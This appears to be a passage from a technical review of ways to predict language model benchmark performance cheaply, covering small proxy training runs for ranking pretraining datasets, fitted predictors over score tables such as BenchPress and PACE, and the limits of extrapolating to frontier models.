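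Ranking the datasets by the accuracy of models with 150 million weights puts about 80% of dataset pairs in the right order. Every model in the suite trains on 100 tokens per weight, so compute grows with the square of model size, and a run at 150 million weights uses about 2% of the compute of a target run. Testing all 25 datasets this way takes a little over half the compute of training one target model.

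A developer could also train models of several sizes on each dataset and extrapolate. The standard version fits two curves, where C is compute and the other constants come from the fit:

loss = A / C^α + E

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k × (loss − L₀))) + b.

Fitting a curve to several small runs should in principle predict rankings better than comparing datasets at a single size, because it can detect that one dataset will overtake another at a larger size. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight such methods, and none beat the single-size ranking for the same compute. The trends they observed often crossed, although real crossings were hard to tell from noise. Each curve also has several constants that must be estimated from a few small runs, which probably cancels much of the advantage.

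The compute needed for a prediction depends heavily on the benchmark. ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, takes about five orders of magnitude less compute to predict than the benchmarks that are hardest to predict. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the smaller models' results were little better than guessing. A benchmark is easy to predict if training on different datasets produces widely spread scores, or if repeated runs on the same dataset produce similar scores. For models with 1 billion weights, the standard deviation between runs with different random seeds was as high as 2 percentage points for some datasets.

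Ranking datasets by the probability that small models give to the correct answer often works better than ranking them by the models' accuracy. On two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, using this probability raised decision accuracy from near chance to about 80%. On two maths benchmarks, the small models' results were still close to useless for predicting the target models' accuracy, even with this measure.

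### How training settings reverse a ranking

Researchers usually train every small model with the same settings, so that only the data differs. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this introduces error. The team that trains the final model will tune its settings to the chosen dataset, so the best dataset is the one that produces the best model when the settings are tuned to it.

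The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, matters most. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 125 million weights separately on DCLM, a filtered web dataset, and on a version with stricter removal of repeated text. DCLM gave lower loss and higher benchmark accuracy at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did better on both measures at a slightly higher rate.

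Tuning the learning rate also changed the ranking of six mixtures of web documents that differed in how much text resembled Wikipedia. A 70:30 mixture looked best at a learning rate of 0.003, but with tuned learning rates its loss was more than 0.05 nats higher than that of a 50:50 mixture.

This also raises a doubt about DataDecide, which set the learning rate by model size and not by dataset, even for the target models. Some of its "correct" answers might change if each target model were tuned separately.

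#### Why a very small learning rate helps

Wang and colleagues propose training the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They explain the idea with a single training step, which changes the loss on validation text by approximately

change in loss = −η × a + (η² / 2) × b.

Here η is the learning rate. The alignment, a, measures how well the direction that improves the training loss also improves the validation loss. The curvature term, b, measures how quickly the benefit fades as the step gets longer. The numbers in this example are invented:

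| Dataset | a | b | Change at η = 0.01 | Change at η = 0.1 | Change at the dataset's best η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 10 | −0.0095 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.8 | 2 | −0.0079 | −0.07 | −0.16 |

At the small rate, the squared term hardly matters, and A ranks higher because its alignment is better. At the larger rate, curvature reverses the order. At very small learning rates, the ranking therefore depends only on alignment and doesn't change with the exact rate.

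But a stable ranking can still be wrong. In the example, B is much better when each dataset gets its own best rate, and that is the comparison Wang and colleagues want to predict. Their method works only if datasets with better alignment also tend to have a lower loss after tuning.

Wang and colleagues found that, across 23 datasets, the loss of a small GPT-2 model trained at a learning rate of one in a million correlated strongly with its best loss over a wide search of settings. They also added up the alignment over the first 2,000 training steps. This sum had a Spearman correlation of about 0.88 with the ranking of tuned large models, even at high learning rates, where the small model's own loss had a correlation below 0.4. They suggest that alignment reflects how similar the training data is to the validation text, and that this similarity also limits how low the loss can go.

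#### The random-feature theory

Wang and colleagues prove a version of this claim for random-feature models, which are simple enough to analyse. These models have a random first layer that stays fixed and a second layer that is trained. As the model gets wider, it can fit the pattern in its training data more exactly. In this theory, the best validation loss a dataset can achieve is that of a perfect fit.

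By the theorem, if two datasets differ in this best loss, a wide enough model ranks them correctly when trained for enough steps at a suitably small learning rate. The proof bounds the difference between each dataset's validation loss and its best loss by a third of the gap between the two best losses. For example, if the best losses are 2.0 and 2.3, the first measured loss is at most 2.1 and the second is at least 2.2.

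To guarantee this, the proof has to make the training loss small. It splits that loss into two parts:

training loss = approximation error + optimization error.

The approximation error is the lowest loss that any second layer could reach with the given random features. It is at most a constant divided by the width, so wider models have less of it. The optimization error is the extra loss that remains because training has not found that best second layer. Apart from a term that shrinks exponentially with width, it is at most

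C₁ × (1 − ηλ)^T + C₂ × (η / B) × approximation error,

where T is the number of steps, B is the number of examples per step, and C₁, C₂ and λ are constants. The first term is the distance that training has yet to cover, and the second is noise from using random batches of examples. A lower learning rate reduces the noise but slows progress. If λ is 0.1 and η is 0.01, the factor (1 − ηλ)^T falls to 0.37 after 1,000 steps and to 0.00005 after 10,000. With a learning rate ten times lower, it is still 0.37 after 10,000 steps.

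The theorem therefore sets a minimum learning rate as well as a maximum, and the minimum is a problem for applying it to language models. The theorem covers models that have nearly finished fitting their data, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their recommended rates are too slow for complete training. The maximum is also a fixed constant for wide models, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer a rate 100 times lower than usual to one 10 times lower, and support for the method comes mainly from the experiments.

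#### What the experiments found

The 23 datasets differed in their mix of sources, quality filtering and removal of repeated text. Wang and colleagues used three models with 70 to 125 million weights as proxies, and models with 774 million and 1 billion weights as targets. For each dataset, they tuned the target over a grid of six learning rates, four batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay, which keeps weights small. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

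With the 774-million-weight target, the Spearman correlation between the proxy and target rankings was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at low ones. If the losses are roughly normally distributed, this means decision accuracy rose from about 78% to about 88%. The low rates also improved the correlation for most individual types of text and for five benchmarks, where the standard rates often gave correlations near zero or negative.

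Wang and colleagues also measured how much worse the best of the proxy's top few datasets was than the best dataset overall, after tuning the target model on each. The gap could exceed 0.25 nats at standard learning rates when the shortlist was short, but was consistently smaller at low rates.

The method also needs little compute. In one test, the ranking was reliable after 27% of the training steps, with a correlation above 0.95. However, the proxies need high-precision arithmetic, because at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ many updates are so small that a 16-bit number format would round them away.

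Two features of the experiments limit how far the results extend. The largest target was only about 14 times the size of the smallest proxy. Also, 10 of the 23 datasets were mixtures from the Pile, a large text collection that also supplied the validation text, so similarity to the validation text may be a better guide there than for a benchmark of maths problems, for example.

The experiments also used each text only once in training. Developers who run short of data repeat it, and the best number of repetitions can depend on model size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a model with 35 million weights had a lower loss after 36 repetitions of Wikipedia-derived text than after 24. In a model little more than twice as large, with 80 million weights, the loss was 0.139 nats lower after 24 repetitions than after 36.

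### Scoring small models on expert solutions

Another approach is to change how the small model is scored, without changing how it is trained. The probability a model assigns to a correct solution to a maths problem can rise long before the model produces its first correct answer.

#### rBridge

Koh and colleagues use this idea in a method called rBridge. They first show why accuracy is a poor signal. On MATH500, a set of competition math problems, a model with 1 billion weights had noisy accuracy that tended to fall with more training, while the accuracy of larger models rose steadily.

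Loss on the benchmark's own answer key can be just as noisy, because answer keys often look unlike the model's training text. Koh and colleagues therefore have a frontier model write out its reasoning for each question, and measure the small model's loss on that reasoning. Across five benchmarks, this loss was on average 75% lower than the loss on the answer key, which suggests that the reasoning is more like the training text.

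They then weight each token by how confident the frontier model was when writing it:

rBridge loss of a token = −ln(small model's probability) × weight.

The weights are rescaled confidences, with 0 for the lowest and 1 for the highest. If the frontier model gave three tokens probabilities of 0.99, 0.70 and 0.40, their weights are 1, 0.51 and 0. A small model pays in full for missing the first token and nothing for missing the third. (The tokenizers may differ, so the calculation assigns the frontier model's probabilities to single letters and averages them within each of the small model's tokens.)

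Koh and colleagues expect confident tokens to matter for the task, such as a step in a calculation, and uncertain ones to reflect wording or layout. This is only roughly true, since the second half of a long word is also very predictable. Still, removing the weights made the predictions worse in all their experiments.

On the 25 DataDecide datasets, rBridge reached a decision accuracy of 80.8% with proxies of fewer than 100 million weights. The best of five other measures, which included the probability of the correct answer, needed 100 to 733 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy. The smallest proxy had 3.7 million weights and was trained on 87 million tokens. At that size, some of the other measures did no better than guessing.

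These figures are averages for two fairly easy benchmarks, ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA. Koh and colleagues left out harder reasoning benchmarks because even the 1.2-billion-weight targets gave noisy results on them. They did predict hard reasoning scores for models with 13 and 32 billion weights, with an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points. But those predictions were for different amounts of training on one dataset, so they don't show that rBridge can choose between datasets for a model of that size.

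#### Eighty simpler measures

Patel, Reddy and colleagues, in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also run small models over expert solutions, but need only the text, not the expert's probabilities. The expert can therefore be a person, or a model whose owner doesn't reveal its probabilities. They compute ten statistics at each token, such as the rank the model gives the expert's token, and average each in eight ways, which produces 80 measures from a single pass.

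Of the 80 metrics, a weighted top-5 accuracy was the best for ranking datasets. It measures how often the expert's token is among the small model's five most probable tokens, with more weight given to common tokens. For example, if a solution has two tokens with weights 3 and 1, and only the first is in the model's top five, the model scores 75%.

The tests used the same 25 datasets, with proxies of 4 to 90 million weights and targets of 1 billion. The best measure ordered more than 85% of pairs correctly using about 0.001% of the target's training compute. Ranking by the proxies' benchmark accuracy needed more than 10% of the target's compute to do as well. At equal compute, the best measure beat rBridge in almost every case.

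The 10,000-fold saving is relative to using benchmark accuracy, which is a poor measure for models this small. Magnusson and colleagues had already ordered over 80% of pairs correctly on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag with 0.01% of the target's compute, using only the probabilities of the answers. The advantage over their method is probably much smaller, at least on those benchmarks.

Patel and colleagues also picked the best measure after seeing how all 80 performed on these datasets, so part of its lead may be luck. A developer with new datasets would have to choose a measure in advance, and the best one changes with the task. For ranking finished models from different companies, the most useful single measure gave more weight to rare tokens, nearly the opposite of the best measure for ranking datasets. rBridge had a Spearman correlation of only 0.33 in that test.

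### Predicting which model will fine-tune better

A proxy may also have to predict how well a model does after fine-tuning. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) tested this on models of the same size. They made 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model by changing the training task, the mix of data or the filtering. They then fine-tuned all 50 and checked how well several measures taken before fine-tuning predicted which model in each of the 1,225 pairs would do better afterward.

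| Measure before fine-tuning | Commonsense reasoning | Questions with retrieved documents | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on filling gaps in a text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Score on retrieval questions, with five examples in the prompt | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Learned combination of five measures | 75% | 73% | 75% |

(The last row gives results for pairs of models that were not used to fit the combination.)

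Ordinary perplexity did much worse than guessing. The model with the lower perplexity was the right choice only about one time in three.

The choice of variants probably explains much of this. Some of the models were trained to predict the next token, some to fill in missing stretches of text, and some to do both. Ordinary perplexity measures only next-token prediction, so it favours models trained on that task, even if training on filling gaps is better preparation for fine-tuning. The result is strong evidence against using perplexity to compare models with different training tasks, but weaker evidence against using it to compare models that differ only in their data.

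Even the learned combination misranks about a quarter of pairs, mostly those whose final scores are close. Zeng and colleagues suggest using it to pick the few most promising candidates to fine-tune.

### Abilities that appear only at scale

The main objection to all these methods is that a small model may reveal nothing about an ability that only large models have. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with 300 million to 3 billion weights scored at chance on MMLU and GSM8K. If small models score at chance whichever dataset they are trained on, their scores can't be used to rank the datasets.

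Steady improvement on individual steps can produce such a jump. If a problem requires ten correct steps, a model that gets each step right half the time, independently of the others, solves 0.1% of such problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. Someone who saw only the weakest models' scores would therefore miss the improvement.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. On only 18 of the tasks (39%) did performance improve smoothly and predictably as the models' loss fell. On the others, it got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, followed no trend or was too noisy to classify. Extrapolation fails after a jump because the curve that fits the small models no longer describes the large ones.

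They also found that the choice of validation text can reverse a comparison between training datasets. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on C4 text. When they measured loss on computer code, C4 seemed better.

Some of the irregular trends may come from the experiments rather than the tasks. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ scores seemed to have no trend in a study whose models all had similar losses, but a trend appeared over a wider range of losses. Lourie, Hu and Cho conclude that researchers must check for a predictable trend in their own setting before relying on one.

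#### Smoother measures

One response is to replace accuracy with a metric that changes gradually. In the ten-step example, the success rate per step rises steadily even while the final score is close to zero. This is why answer probabilities made the programming benchmarks predictable in DataDecide, and why rBridge works with a model that can barely do maths.

Patel and colleagues tested whether such measures also extrapolate better. They used the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, to predict its accuracy on ten benchmarks after 1.4 million steps. The average error was 2.4 percentage points with measures based on expert solutions, compared with 5.9 for predictions from loss and 5.5 for predictions from compute. But the expert-solution measures were the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks. On ARC Easy they were off by 4.9 points, while the prediction from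 loss was off by 0.1. The researchers tested a single model over time, so their results don't show that the method extrapolates from small models to large ones.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple formula relates accuracy directly to training compute, and disputes the view that accuracy is unpredictable. Such a formula would be useful for planning a single model, but it is less clear that it would help in choosing between datasets. One of the eight extrapolation methods in DataDecide also predicted accuracy directly from compute, and it did no better than ranking small models of one size.

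#### Better tuning

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), including two of the researchers behind the 39% figure, have since offered a more optimistic explanation for failures at small scale. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, they argue that small models follow regular trends in loss, but that poor tuning usually hides them. They trained models with 4 to 34 million weights under many random settings, fitted a trend to the best results, and tested it on models with up to 268 million weights.

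| Settings tried per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible trend |
| 16 | Too noisy to fit reliably |
| 64 | Clear trend, but weak extrapolation |
| 256 | Accurate trend |

Small models need this much searching because few settings work well for them. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With four random tries, the chance of finding at least one such setting is about 28% for the smaller model and 73% for the larger one.

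The search is practical because small runs take so little compute. If the amount of data grows in proportion to model size, one run with 1 billion weights takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. Trying 256 settings on each of 25 datasets would take 6,400 of the small runs, or about a tenth of the compute of the large one. This would give every dataset its own best settings more directly than a low learning rate does, at least at the smallest size.

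Extrapolating far beyond the data is unreliable even with good tuning. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit with independent sets of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it. The main cause was variation in the estimated floor, which is the loss that would remain however large the model became.

This problem arose in a comparison of two ways of placing a model's normalization layers, which keep its internal values in a stable range. One design, pre-norm, did better at every size near those of the trained models. When each design had its own estimated floor, the other design was predicted to overtake pre-norm eventually. When both had the same floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. The prediction for very large models depended on whether the two designs were assumed to share a floor, which the small models could not test.

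Lourie and colleagues also limit their optimism to changes in the model, such as its architecture. When the training data is fixed, models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, so a lower loss reliably indicates a better model. This no longer holds when the data changes, and they consider the choice of data an unsolved problem for small-scale experiments.

This seems too pessimistic for easy benchmarks, since models with 4 million weights can correctly predict which of two datasets is better for a target 250 times their size in most cases. However, the comparisons of 23 and 25 datasets used targets with at most about 1 billion weights, and Koh and colleagues note that reasoning often becomes reliable only above 7 billion. For a model meant to reason well, a developer can use small runs to discard the weakest datasets, but should compare the remaining ones at a size where the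 models score clearly above chance.

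## Predictors fitted to many models' scores

The PRISM bound compares two models without using results from any others. A fitted predictor is fitted to past models' scores to estimate how scores on one benchmark relate to scores on another, and it assumes that the new model follows the same pattern. Its inputs can be published scores or results from small training runs like those in the last section.

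The usual starting point is a score table, with a row for each model, a column for each benchmark and many empty cells. This invented example has only one empty cell.

| Model | Science questions | Coding | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 32 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 38 |
| 4 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| New | 65 | 50 | ? |

A least-squares line through the four complete rows gives

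agent score = 35 + 0.96 × (science score − 55),

which predicts 44.6 for the new model. The same calculation with the coding scores predicts 39.2. The science line explains 98% of the variation in the agent scores and the coding line explains 75%. Weighting the two predictions by these percentages gives 42.3. This is one of the methods tested by Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, though they required at least five models with scores on both benchmarks.

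The science line misses the four known agent scores by an average of 1.2 points, but it was fitted to those same scores. If we leave out each model in turn, refit the line and predict the missing score, the average error is 2.3 points. This leave-one-out error is a better estimate of the method's error on a new model of the same kind.

### ProxyLM

Anugraha, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *ProxyLM*, wanted to know how well a multilingual model would translate a given language after fine-tuning, without doing the fine-tuning. Their predictor takes three kinds of input:

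- the scores of smaller or untuned models on the same data
- features of the dataset, such as its size and the overlap in words between training and test text
- distances between the two languages in geography, ancestry and grammar.

The regressor was XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The targets were two translation models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights, and the smallest proxy had 100 million.

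For translation to or from English, the typical (root mean square) error was 3.89 points of BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The best earlier method, which used no proxy scores, had an error of 9.39 points. One of the most useful proxies was the target model before fine-tuning. When the predictor was applied to a language missing from its fitting data, using that proxy alone reduced the error for one target model from about 13 points to 5.4.

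Evaluation with the smallest proxies was up to 37 times faster than fine-tuning and testing the large model. This speedup applies to each new dataset or language, but fitting the regressor first requires fine-tuning the large model on many others.

ProxyLM predicts how a known model will do on new data, while the more recent methods below mostly predict how a new model will do on known benchmarks.

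### Agent benchmarks from cheap questions

For each of four agent benchmarks, *PACE* predicts a model's score using 100 questions selected from 19 cheaper benchmarks. Running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified costs about $595 at the paper's prices. Most of the cheap questions cost less than two cents each, so 100 of them cost about $2.

The method chooses some questions only because the models' results on them correlate with the agent scores. It chooses others both for that correlation and because they contribute strongly to the main patterns in the whole table of answers. It then compresses each model's answers into a few numbers and fits a regression to those numbers.

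The compression matters because the study had only 14 models, and a regression with 100 weights can fit 14 scores perfectly yet fail to predict the score of a new model. Lasso, a standard regression method that drops most of its inputs, fitted the SWT-Bench scores with an error of 0.00 points, but its leave-one-out error was 7.77 points. The next table gives the leave-one-out results for PACE.

| Agent benchmark | Task | Mean error (points) | Spearman correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
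|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Research with tools | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 2.09 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fixing bugs shown in images | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | Writing tests that expose bugs | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | | 3.80 | 0.81 | 84% |

On SWE-bench Verified, Lasso's predictions had a mean error of only 2.82 points, but their Spearman correlation with the true scores was 0.15, so they were a very poor guide to the models' order. The 14 models evidently have similar scores, so almost any guess near the average would be close.

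The choice of questions is also odd. For SWE-bench Verified, a text-only programming benchmark, 63 of the 100 questions come from two benchmarks of visual puzzles and web pages. According to the paper, these questions were chosen because they separate frontier models sharply, but luck probably contributes. If a random seven of the 14 models answered each of the 59,714 questions in the pool correctly, about 17 questions would be answered correctly by exactly the seven best models. The leave-one-out test accounts for this because it repeats the selection without the held-out model.

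A bigger weakness of the test is that 11 of the 14 models share a developer with another model in the set. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 is held out, the predictor is still fitted to Claude Opus 4.5's scores. Scores for a model from a new developer could be harder to predict.

### Filling in a large score table

Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 2,604 of the possible model-benchmark pairs (23.3%) have a score. Their predictor, BenchPress, estimates the missing scores.

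It first converts each percentage score s to a logit, ln(s / (100 − s)), because a point is harder to gain near the top of the scale. Adding 1 to the logit raises a score of 50 to 73, but a score of 90 only to 96. After putting all benchmarks on a common scale, it fits

score = overall level + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂.

The model offset is higher for stronger models, and the benchmark offset accounts for differences in difficulty. Each model also has two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and each benchmark has v₁ and v₂. Their products allow the formula to predict higher scores on some kinds of benchmark than a model's overall strength would suggest. The fitting procedure chooses these numbers to match the known cells, with a penalty on large values, and the formula then predicts the score in every empty cell.

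Zeng and Papailiopoulos used two products because predictions of hidden scores were best with two and got worse with more. They also report that two factors explain over 90% of the variation in parts of the table with no gaps. Those parts are small, however. One has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and five factors are always enough to explain all the differences among six models.

| What the predictor knows about the target model | Median error (points) |
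|---|---|
| A random half of its scores | 4.6 |
| Its scores on five selected benchmarks | 3.93 |
| One score, for a newly released model | 9.20 |
| Five scores, for a newly released model | 4.83 |
| Ten scores, for a newly released model | 2.57 |

The five selected benchmarks are GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose them using the same table they used to measure the error, so the error of 3.93 is probably too low for future models. The tests on new releases are more realistic because the fit for each of 27 models used only models released earlier.

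All but the first of these figures also include the known scores, as predictions with zero error. Suppose a new model has 25 published scores and the predictor is given ten of them. The median error over all 25 is then only the third-smallest of the 15 real prediction errors. The typical error on a score that the predictor isn't given must therefore be larger than 2.57 points.

Part of the error comes from the table, since different testing software can change the same model's score by more than five points. Still, BenchPress ranked 84% of model pairs correctly on a benchmark, and 92% of pairs whose true scores differed by at least five points.

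GPT-5.5 did about as well when it was given the scores of five similar models without any names, with a median error of 4.70 points. When the names of the models and benchmarks were included, its error fell to 3.50 points, possibly because it had memorized some of the published scores.

### Distances between models' answers

A table of scores doesn't show which questions each model got wrong. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, use the answers themselves. Their method has four steps:

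1. Give the new model a few questions that the reference models have already answered.
2. Turn each answer into a vector. For free text, an embedding model does this.
3. Measure the distance between every two models' answers, and place the models as points in an eight-dimensional space that preserves these distances as well as possible. The researchers call it the data kernel perspective space.
4. Fit a regression from the reference models' positions to their full benchmark scores, and apply it to the new model's position.

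For multiple-choice questions, each answer becomes a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If the new model's answers differ from model A's on one of four questions and from model B's on three, the distances are √2 ≈ 1.41 and √6 ≈ 2.45. The new model's predicted score then tends to be closer to A's. The method doesn't require grading the new model's answers, which helps when grading is expensive.

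Helm, Johnson and Priebe tested the method on four tasks from HELM-Lite, a public benchmark suite, with up to 95 models. They left the target's whole model family out of the fit, a stricter test than leaving out one model. The table compares the method's mean error, in points on a scale of 0 to 100, with that of simply grading the target's answers to the same questions.

| Task | Average of reference models | 4 questions, graded directly | 4 questions, distance method | 64 questions, graded directly | 64 questions, distance method |
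|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reasoning | 9.3 | 19.6 | 6.8 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Medical exams | 13.1 | 17.7 | 9.7 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Translation | 4.9 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Competition maths | 23.4 | 16.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 | 7.0 |

With four questions, the method is much better than direct grading. With 64, its advantage is small on three tasks, and direct grading is better on maths.

#### The guarantee and its assumptions

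Helm, Johnson and Priebe also prove that, with enough reference models, copying the score of the nearest one has a lower mean squared error than grading the target on the same questions. The proof makes two main assumptions:

- If two models are a distance d apart, their full benchmark scores differ by at most γ × d, for some constant γ.
- The population that supplies the reference models covers every kind of model, so a large enough sample contains one very close to any target.

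Let d be the measured distance to the nearest reference model, and let c be the largest error in any model's position. The true distance is then at most d + 2c, so

prediction error ≤ γ × (d + 2c).

If γ is 10 points per unit of distance, d is 0.3 and c is 0.05, the error is at most 4 points. Adding reference models makes d smaller, and repeated answers from each model make c smaller, though one answer is enough if every model always gives the same answer to the same question. The error from grading a fixed set of questions stays the same as reference models are added, so the nearest-model prediction eventually becomes more accurate.

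Like the feature part of the PRISM bound, this formula multiplies a maximum rate of change by a distance. One can calculate PRISM's rate from the weights of the target's head, but nobody knows γ, so the formula can't bound the error for a particular model.

The assumption about γ is also very strong when there are few questions. Two models that give identical answers to four multiple-choice questions are at distance zero, so the assumption requires them to have identical scores on the full benchmark. But they could disagree on hundreds of the remaining questions, and adding reference models would not remove the resulting error. Helm, Johnson and Priebe say that with a subset of the questions the assumption holds only in a probabilistic sense. The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

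#### When models have answered different questions

The original method requires all models to answer the same questions. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by also comparing answers to similar questions. The new version can use the target model's answers on some benchmarks to predict its score on another that it has never attempted.

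On 18 HELM tasks with 93 models, the mean error for such cells was 10.4 points, practically the same as the 10.5 for a score-only method based on BenchPress. With ten models in the table it was 12.0, compared with 13.9. On a second collection, with 45 models, the answers helped more, and the errors were 7.0 and 9.6 points. (These are means, so they aren't comparable with the medians that Zeng and Papailiopoulos report.)

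In these tests, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues hid cells at random. They note that real gaps are not random, because whether anyone tests a model on a benchmark depends on the model's developer, release date and expected performance. If developers tend to leave out their models' bad results, a predictor fitted to the published scores will overestimate the missing ones.

### Targets stronger than the models in the fit

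Fitted predictors do worst on models that are better than all earlier ones, and people often want predictions for such models. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with complete results for at least 84 models. Each method had to estimate a target model's score on the full benchmark from its answers to at most 50 questions.

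Prediction worked well when the targets were a random sample of the models. A regression on 50 randomly chosen questions had a 37% lower error than the plain average of the 50 results, and did better than most methods that select questions carefully. But when the researchers fitted the methods to the weaker models and used the strongest as targets, most methods did not consistently beat the plain average. The plain average is itself imprecise, with a standard error of 6.5 points on 50 questions for a model whose true accuracy is 70%.

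In an example from image recognition, the regression more than halved the error of the plain average when it was fitted to models of all strengths. When it was fitted only to models below 80% accuracy, it still worked for similar targets but did much worse for targets above 80%. This is probably because the weaker models rarely solve the hardest questions, so their results contain little information about which of those questions a better model will solve.

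The fitted methods also tended to have larger errors when the target's answers were less similar to those of the models in the fit. The plain average's errors showed no such pattern.

The other methods in this section have the same weakness. PACE's errors may grow for models with a new architecture or training method, according to the paper on PACE. In the distance method, a prediction copied from the nearest model can never exceed the best reference score, so if that score is 80 and the target's true score is 90, the error is at least 10 points. A linear regression can predict a higher score, but only by assuming that the trend continues. Helm, Johnson and Priebe reply that most people test models below the frontier or check that a modified model has not got worse, which is a fair defence for those uses.

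Predictors are more accurate on new models when fitted to recent ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of the newest third of their models with smaller errors when they fitted the predictor to the middle third than when they fitted it to the oldest third.

#### Correcting the prediction with the target's own answers

One method in the comparison did consistently beat the plain average, even for stronger targets. Augmented inverse propensity weighting, or AIPW, uses past models to predict the target's result on each question, then corrects the average of the target's real results:

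estimate = average on the questions asked + (1 − n/N) × (predicted average on the other questions − predicted average on the questions asked),

where n is the number of questions asked and N is the number in the benchmark. Suppose a model gets 60% right on 50 of 1,000 questions. If the predicted averages are 64% for those 50 and 70% for the rest, the sample was probably harder than the benchmark as a whole. The estimate is 60 + 0.95 × 6 = 65.7%.

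A uniform error in the predictions does not change the estimate. If all the predictions were ten points too high, the difference between the two averages would still be six points. The gains are modest, though, and shrink as the target model gets further ahead of the models used to fit the predictor.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) has since reduced prediction errors further with a regression that also uses combinations of questions. The regression does less well when there are very few past models. Even a better regression has to learn from past models, so a target unlike any of them remains a problem.

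### Differences in preparation

Two models of equal general ability can score differently because one trained on more material like the test. This makes scores on one benchmark a poor guide to scores on another. To give every model the same preparation, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, took 61 models with up to 14 billion weights and fine-tuned each one separately on the training questions of 24 benchmarks before testing it.

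Kendall's tau measures how closely two benchmarks agree in ranking models. It is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without fine-tuning, the average tau was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs on average. With fine-tuning, the average tau was 0.76, so they agreed on about 88%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For NQ-Open, a test of factual knowledge, the average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

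Fine-tuning also made the score table simpler, with a single factor then explaining 86% of the variation in scores. This suggests that much of the apparent difference in ability between models is a difference in preparation. Some agreement is expected because the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion weights, and large models usually score higher than small ones. But the range was the same without fine-tuning, so it can't explain the improvement.

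The researchers also found that a base model's perplexity predicted its performance after fine-tuning. Perplexity did not predict this in the earlier experiment by Zeng, Hui and colleagues, probably because those models had different training tasks.

Equal preparation helps someone choose a model to fine-tune. It doesn't fill in the missing scores in an ordinary score table, because those scores are for models as released. It also requires access to the weights and a fine-tuning run for every combination of model and benchmark, which came to 1,464 runs in this study.

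### Why an average error is not a limit

A predictor with a low average error can still be far off for some models. If it is off by one point for 98 models and by 51 points for two, its average error is two points. PACE's average error of 3.8 points is compatible with an error of ten points or more for up to 38% of models.

A developer can get a limit on a new model's prediction error from the individual errors on models left out of the fit. Suppose there are 14 such models. If the new model is a random draw from the same population, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 15, so the chance that it exceeds all 14 earlier errors is 1 in 15, or about 7%. Reducing that chance to 1% takes 99 left-out models, more than the whole table of Zeng and Papailiopoulos contains.

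This argument, known as conformal prediction, works whatever the shape of the errors, provided the new model is a random draw from the same population as the earlier ones. A new frontier model doesn't meet that condition, because its developer built it to be better than its predecessors, often with a new training method. The recorded errors don't show how accurate the predictor is for such a model.

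Even when the assumption holds, the probability is an average over models. BenchPress provides intervals meant to contain 90% of the true scores, but its typical error is about 40 times as large for the hardest model to predict as for the easiest. Intervals with a 90% success rate overall could contain the true score every time for eight models in ten and only half the time for the other two.

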